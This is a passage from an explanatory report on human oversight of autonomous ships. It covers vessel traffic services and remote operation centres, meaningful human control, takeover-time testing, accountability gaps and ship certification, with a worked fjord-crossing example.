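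If nobody answers at the ROC either, the VTS can still hold the ferry, stop the tanker and send the tug, which are most of the steps that matter in the first ten minutes. It should warn others before it has an explanation, because a late warning could do far more harm than a false alarm, which would delay the tanker by a few minutes.

### Should a VTS have more control?

One argument for giving a VTS more control is that, according to IALA's December draft, it often has more information and better situational awareness than any single ship in its area. More control would also give coastal states someone under their own jurisdiction in charge when the master works in another country. A ship with no crew cannot respond to a shouted warning or a pilot's boat alongside, so a direct way to stop it would be valuable if its company failed to react.

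A remote stop button in the traffic centre would be a poor way to handle an autonomous ship in trouble. The VTS operator could stop the ship in front of a tanker, or on a bend where the current would push it ashore. The button would also give hackers another route to the ship's controls, and a single centre might have these buttons for many ships. After an accident, the company could blame the VTS for pressing the button or for not pressing it. The *Helge Ingstad* collision also shows that a centre may lack the overview it would need to use the button well.

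A VTS could instead send ships limits that software can read, such as a closed area or a maximum speed. Each ship would plan its own manoeuvre within those limits, in keeping with the principle that a VTS states only the result it wants. This would be quicker than a radio call that a remote operator has to interpret. The messages would need digital signatures, and the ship would need permission to break a limit to avoid an immediate collision. A mistake would also affect more ships than a spoken one. If the VTS closed the wrong part of the fairway, every autonomous ship nearby might stop or turn at the same time, and the crews of other ships among them would have to work out why.

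Another objection is that supervising limits for several autonomous ships would leave a VTS operator less time for yachts and ferries. Shipping companies would also keep the savings from removing crews, while the public paid for the extra work ashore.

On balance, the case for giving the ROC more duties is stronger than the case for giving the VTS more power. A coastal state could require, as a condition of entry, that the ROC report a fallback state immediately, keep a named person whom the VTS can contact through a link that does not depend on the ship, and answer within a set time, perhaps one minute. In the fairway example, a report in minute 1 would have given the tanker's master two more minutes without the VTS needing any control over the ship.

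## What would make human oversight from shore meaningful?

The VTS gains little from being able to reach a named person in the ROC within a minute unless that person understands the ship and can change what it does. Similarly, a company's assurance that a qualified operator is always watching means little unless the company also explains what that operator can make the ship do.

Most work on what makes human oversight meaningful has concerned weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and many governments took up the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that could also apply to cars and other civilian machines.

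### Tracking and tracing

They start from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. People control an action if the process that produces it would respond to good reasons for acting differently, and if they have accepted that process as their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to. Someone who has been brainwashed acts on reasons that another person planted.

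For machines, this gives two conditions, both necessary for control. One is **tracking**, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would still respond correctly if those facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It gave good answers, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, a ship's cameras might reliably recognise kayaks by their bright colours but miss a grey one.

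**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible. That person need not be the one at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. A manager who assigned six ships to one operator could likewise be responsible for an alert that the operator missed.

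Gaps in responsibility can arise even when everyone is competent and means well. Suppose the designers know the cameras miss small boats when the sun is low, but assume the operator will look out for them. The operator accepts responsibility for the watch, but believes the cameras detect everything. Nobody both understands the weakness and feels responsible for it, so the tracing condition fails.

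On this account, people can exercise control well before the event, for example by deciding where a system may operate. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) take the stricter view that control is meaningful only if a human is close enough to the system's individual decisions to be responsible for them, and that deciding when and how to use a system is not enough. They conclude that meaningful human control is not viable in some maritime applications, partly because communication at sea is limited. Their clearest example is underwater vehicles, which radio signals generally cannot reach.

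The broader definition is more useful for cargo ships, since nobody ashore could assess every small change of course. It is also easier to abuse, because a company could claim that a signed design document counts as control. States have not settled whether international law requires such control at sea. Mandrioli discusses this question in *Autonomous Navigation and International Law*.

### Six conditions an authority can test

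Neither definition specifies what an inspector should look for in a ROC. An inspector could test for tracking and tracing by asking whether the remote operator has enough information, time, authority, physical means and competence, and whether someone is accountable for each decision that shapes the operator's job.

Operators have enough **information** if they know enough to disagree with the software. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how operators lacked such information in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The automatic system received the cooling water level in one tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

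*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a proposal for certifying autonomous ships gradually, would require the operator's display to show the surroundings, sensor data, equipment status, proposed paths and performance measurements. An inspector can easily check that these items are present, but a more demanding authority would ask which sensor supplies each fact the operator needs and whether the software receives anything the operator can't see. It could also freeze one camera feed during a simulated watch and count how many operators notice.

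An authority could test whether there is enough **time** by comparing measured takeover times with the time available in the worst situation that the operational envelope permits. The average takeover time is a poor guide because the slow takeovers are the ones that end in collisions. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of takeovers are fast enough, the authority would need 59 independent trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To show the same for 99 per cent of takeovers with the same confidence, it would need 299. Some trials should have no alarm, so that the operator has to notice the danger unprompted.

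An operator with **authority** may stop the ship or send for a tug without asking permission, and without being penalised if there turns out to be no danger. The maritime authority could examine records of these interventions and how the company responded to unnecessary ones. Albrecht and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", in which people approve what they cannot properly assess, for example because they feel pressure not to slow the system down. If operators have approved all 1,000 manoeuvres the software proposed, the software may be excellent or the operators may not be checking. Including some bad proposals in a simulated watch would help to show which explanation is right.

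The physical means need to be tested on the real ship. With the ship at the quay and its main power off, an operator in the ROC could try to close a fuel valve, lower the anchor and release the towline. The connection also needs testing. In May 2026, IMO recorded a view that work on the Code did not yet sufficiently reflect connectivity and that network capacity should be analysed. For a single ship, the company could measure capacity along the whole route at the busiest time of day instead of submitting the supplier's coverage map.

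Authorities already have some material for judging **competence**. Neurohr and colleagues describe a standard from the classification society DNV that lists the skills operators need in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo. EMSA commissioned a similar list, based on three types of ship, for designing a basic and an advanced course. Both lists cover what to teach, but an operator can pass a course and then lose the skill. An authority should therefore also ask when each operator last steered this ship by hand, and see how they handle a fault that the course did not cover.

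For **accountability**, the company could name the person who accepted each limit, such as the number of ships per operator or the lowest permitted visibility. The authority could then interview designers and operators separately. If the designers say that the operator will deal with kayaks and the operator says that the software sees them, the authority has found the gap described above.

Operators also have a duty to make oversight meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. The designers must make this check possible. For a remote operator, this implies a right to refuse a watch. A company could show that this right exists by producing cases in which someone used it.

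### Which condition fails first between Herøya and Brevik?

In the earlier example, a motorboat comes out from behind an island half a nautical mile ahead of the container ship. With the ship moving at seven knots, the two meet in 90 seconds. Suppose everything on the ship is working and its operator also looks after one other ship, but the software fails to recognise the boat. If the ship needs 40 seconds after a command to get out of the way, the operator has 50 seconds to notice the boat, understand the situation and act.

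Suppose that in the company's trials, operators took 35 seconds on average but the slowest tenth took more than 70. The company could truthfully report that the average operator has 15 seconds to spare, yet at least one takeover in ten would come too late. All these figures are invented. If an alarm sounded in the trials, operators would have responded faster than they would here, where there is no alarm.

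The operator is there to correct the software's mistakes. The table lists what else would have to go wrong on this crossing before each condition failed.

| Condition | What else has to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Time | Nothing |
| Information | Fog hides the boat, or the data link weakens |
| Competence | The mistake is of a kind that the operator has never practised |
| Authority | The operator needs the master's permission to stop, and the master is busy |
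| Physical means | The steering jams, or a fire outlasts the extinguishing gas |
| Accountability | An investigator asks who accepted the 50 seconds, and nobody did |

Lack of time is therefore the first obstacle. Slowing the ship would help only a little. At four knots, it would meet the boat after 106 seconds instead of 90, because most of the closing speed comes from the boat. The ship would also turn more slowly.

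A sensor on the island would help more. If it detected the boat a mile away, the operator would have 140 seconds, twice the time that is enough for 90% of operators. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* mentions that a European project had earlier proposed adding sensors on shore, though for cost reasons. But if the same recognition software processes the sensor's data, it could miss the boat again.

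If operators ashore had enough time to respond, the next problem would probably be a lack of physical means, at least in a serious fire. Displays and training cannot replace a second extinguishing system.

### Seafarers, companies and critics

Organisations that represent people at sea want stronger rules on the human element. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) was a draft submission to IMO. Its listed co-sponsors were the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, a federation of shipmasters' associations, the transport workers' federation ITF and the Nautical Institute, a professional body. They wanted enough people on duty to respond effectively to emergencies and system failures, with fatigue taken into account. They also said operators should not have to vouch for the safety of a task that the flag state wants people on board to do, or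 be overburdened with systems and screens.

The draft was most cautious about letting one master be responsible for several ships. An IMO working group had supported this in principle, but Germany and the co-sponsors wanted to keep the existing principles of safe manning in the voluntary Code and explore the idea only in the experience-building phase.

According to IMO, the Cook Islands delegation was concerned in May 2026 that the draft Code took too little account of the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a just transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries.

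An opponent could argue that unions defend jobs as well as safety, and that rules modelled on a ship's crew will keep people at sea who would be safer ashore. This is a good argument against fixing the number of crew for its own sake, because most of the lives that autonomous ships might save would be saved by having nobody aboard. It is a much weaker argument against requiring whoever is in charge to be able to handle an emergency, since people on other ships would still be at risk.

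Industry worries more about rules that come too early. One Sea, an association of companies working on autonomous shipping, asked IMO to standardise data collection in the experience-building phase, identify barriers to the uptake of technology, and set strict timelines. IMO also records an unattributed warning that the Code should not create unintended barriers where technology and experience are still evolving.

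The warning is reasonable up to a point. A rule giving every operator at least 60 seconds might be too lax for a ship among islands and needlessly strict for one that can safely hold position for an hour. But the six tests above measure results and let the company choose the technology. The Code is not very strict on this subject either. When Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction, IMO postponed the proposal until the experience-building phase.

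Companies also have yet to prove that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions, though most of their savings depend on it. In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of this. They want to make such supervision possible themselves, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

Elish raises a different objection, that a human supervisor can end up protecting the system instead of the public. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set it off and had chosen not to shut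 the reactor down.

Her more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had found no basis for charging the company.

The best argument for blaming operators is that some do neglect their work. The Uber driver had been looking at her phone, and Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Operators would also have less reason to stay alert if nobody could blame them for anything. But blame is fair only when the operator had a real chance to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An operator who spent the 50 seconds working out which of two ships had raised an alarm did not really have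 an opportunity, unlike one who spent them on the phone.

This makes the takeover trials useful after an accident as well as before approval. If the company's own figures show that one operator in ten would have taken over too late, the company will find it hard to argue that the operator in the accident should have taken over in time.

### Software that explains itself

The *Review*, which covers 100 studies, found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when explanations would be most valuable but operators have the least time to read them. It proposes software that would estimate the operator's workload and adjust how much of an explanation to show, perhaps only how close another ship will pass and which collision rule applies.

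This would shorten the time an operator needs to work out what the software is doing. But the framework is only a proposal, and adapting the display carries a risk. If the software wrongly classifies an operator as overloaded, it might hide the detail that would have revealed its mistake. An explanation also can't include a boat that the software hasn't detected.

A clear explanation can make a bad plan more convincing. Albrecht and colleagues point out that even experts tend to give automated advice too much weight, sometimes against their own better judgement. An authority should therefore ask whether explanations help operators reject wrong proposals, because approving good proposals faster saves time but does not improve oversight.

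### Certifying the centre

Safety analysts currently treat a ROC as part of whichever ship they are assessing, so they may start again with each new ship. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards for a generic ROC, covering both technical faults and human error. An assessor could reuse its entries and focus on what is different about a particular ship and ROC.

The idea addresses a gap in research on communication between ship and ROC. One literature review they cite found only one hazard analysis method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to this communication. Another found only two risk model studies that dealt with it.

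EMSA's 19-step risk assessment tool partly fills this gap. It identifies the scenarios in which the ROC has to intervene and the information it needs to do so. It then assesses whether the intervention would work, given the operator's response time and workload. An authority could run the takeover trials on each of those scenarios.

Certification should also cover dangers that arise when nothing is broken. Neurohr and colleagues draw on a car standard for equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The motorboat behind the island is an example, because the cameras and software may be working normally when they miss it.

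The database is still a concept, so there is no evidence yet that it makes certification faster or safer. Assessors who rely on a generic list could also overlook what is unusual about a ship. A certificate describes the centre on the day of the inspection, but the number of ships, the software and the people on shift keep changing, so a company would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each significant change.

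In May 2026 IMO noted a view that the draft Code left it unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue a ship's provisional certificates before its trials. The trials put the coastal state's waters at risk, but the flag state will be responsible for the ship afterwards.

### Limits on where the ship may sail

Keeping a ship out of a difficult situation is often easier than making it handle one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under meaningful control even if it couldn't safely deal with cyclists. A ferry company could probably agree to keep clear of the container ship's track. Closing part of a fjord to kayaks and motorboats would be much harder to justify, because their users would lose access so that a company could save on crew.

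It may be better on this route to limit when the ship relies on supervision alone. The operator could take control before the ship reached the island and steer until the ship had passed it. They would then already know what traffic was nearby when the boat appeared, and would only have to spot the boat and react. If the operator was not ready, the ship would wait in a safe area.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, consider a similar arrangement workable in principle for cars. The car hands control to the driver at a planned point, just before it leaves the roads its software is approved for, and pulls over if the driver does not respond. On the crossing to Brevik, the arrangement would mean that the operator could not look after another ship at the same time. If this took up ten minutes of each crossing, two ships could still share an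 operator as long as they were scheduled so that those minutes did not overlap.

### A ship that is safe when nobody responds

Frizell and Weir advise against arrangements in which automation is in control and a person monitors it, ready to take over if it fails. The person would lack practice, as Bainbridge described, and would face a sudden failure in a complex situation with no time to catch up on events. Their paper is about warships, and it argues largely from experience with cars rather than from an experiment.

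They also show how such an arrangement can arise by accident. A company automates two jobs that two people used to do, then asks one person to monitor both. Each change looks like sensible help for the crew, but together they leave one person with monitoring work, which people do badly. Plans to have one navigator ashore look after several ships could have the same result.

The alternative is a ship that neither suffers nor causes harm if nobody ashore reacts. An authority could test this by running every scenario on its list with the ROC switched off. In the motorboat scenario, the ship would have to avoid a collision by itself, perhaps using a second detection system with different sensors and software. In a fire, it would have to start extinguishing by itself, but only after a reliable check that nobody was in the compartment.

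It is hard to prove that a ship is this safe. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one crossing in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, a company would need about 30,000 crossings without a serious failure. At one crossing a day, that would take 82 years. Companies could pool their data and run simulations, but simulations include only the dangers that someone thought of.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is about how far people can trust the machine's performance. It also notes that US transport policy no longer assumed that autonomous systems needed human control, while US defence policy still required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A ship that is safe with no human response relies mostly on indirect rather than direct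 control for protection against sudden dangers.

Oversight is still necessary, because the MASS Code requires somebody to be ready to take over and no design covers everything. A ship that is drifting, burning or leaking oil may need decisions for hours, which is long enough for a person to understand the situation and call for help. People also have to judge whether trust in the automation is still justified. If the ship brakes for no apparent reason three times in a week, each stop may be harmless, but together they could indicate a failing sensor.

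The operator becomes more like a manager of the ship's risks, who decides whether it should sail and handles emergencies that unfold slowly. They no longer have to rescue the ship within 50 seconds. Under the strict definition that Albrecht and colleagues use, deciding when a ship may sail would not by itself count as meaningful control, but an operator with 50 seconds and two ships to watch would also struggle to meet that definition.

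The six conditions still apply to the new job, though the tests would differ. Operators would rarely be short of time, but their authority would matter more because keeping a ship in port costs money every day. An approving authority could ask how often operators had refused to let a ship sail and whether the company had ever overruled them.
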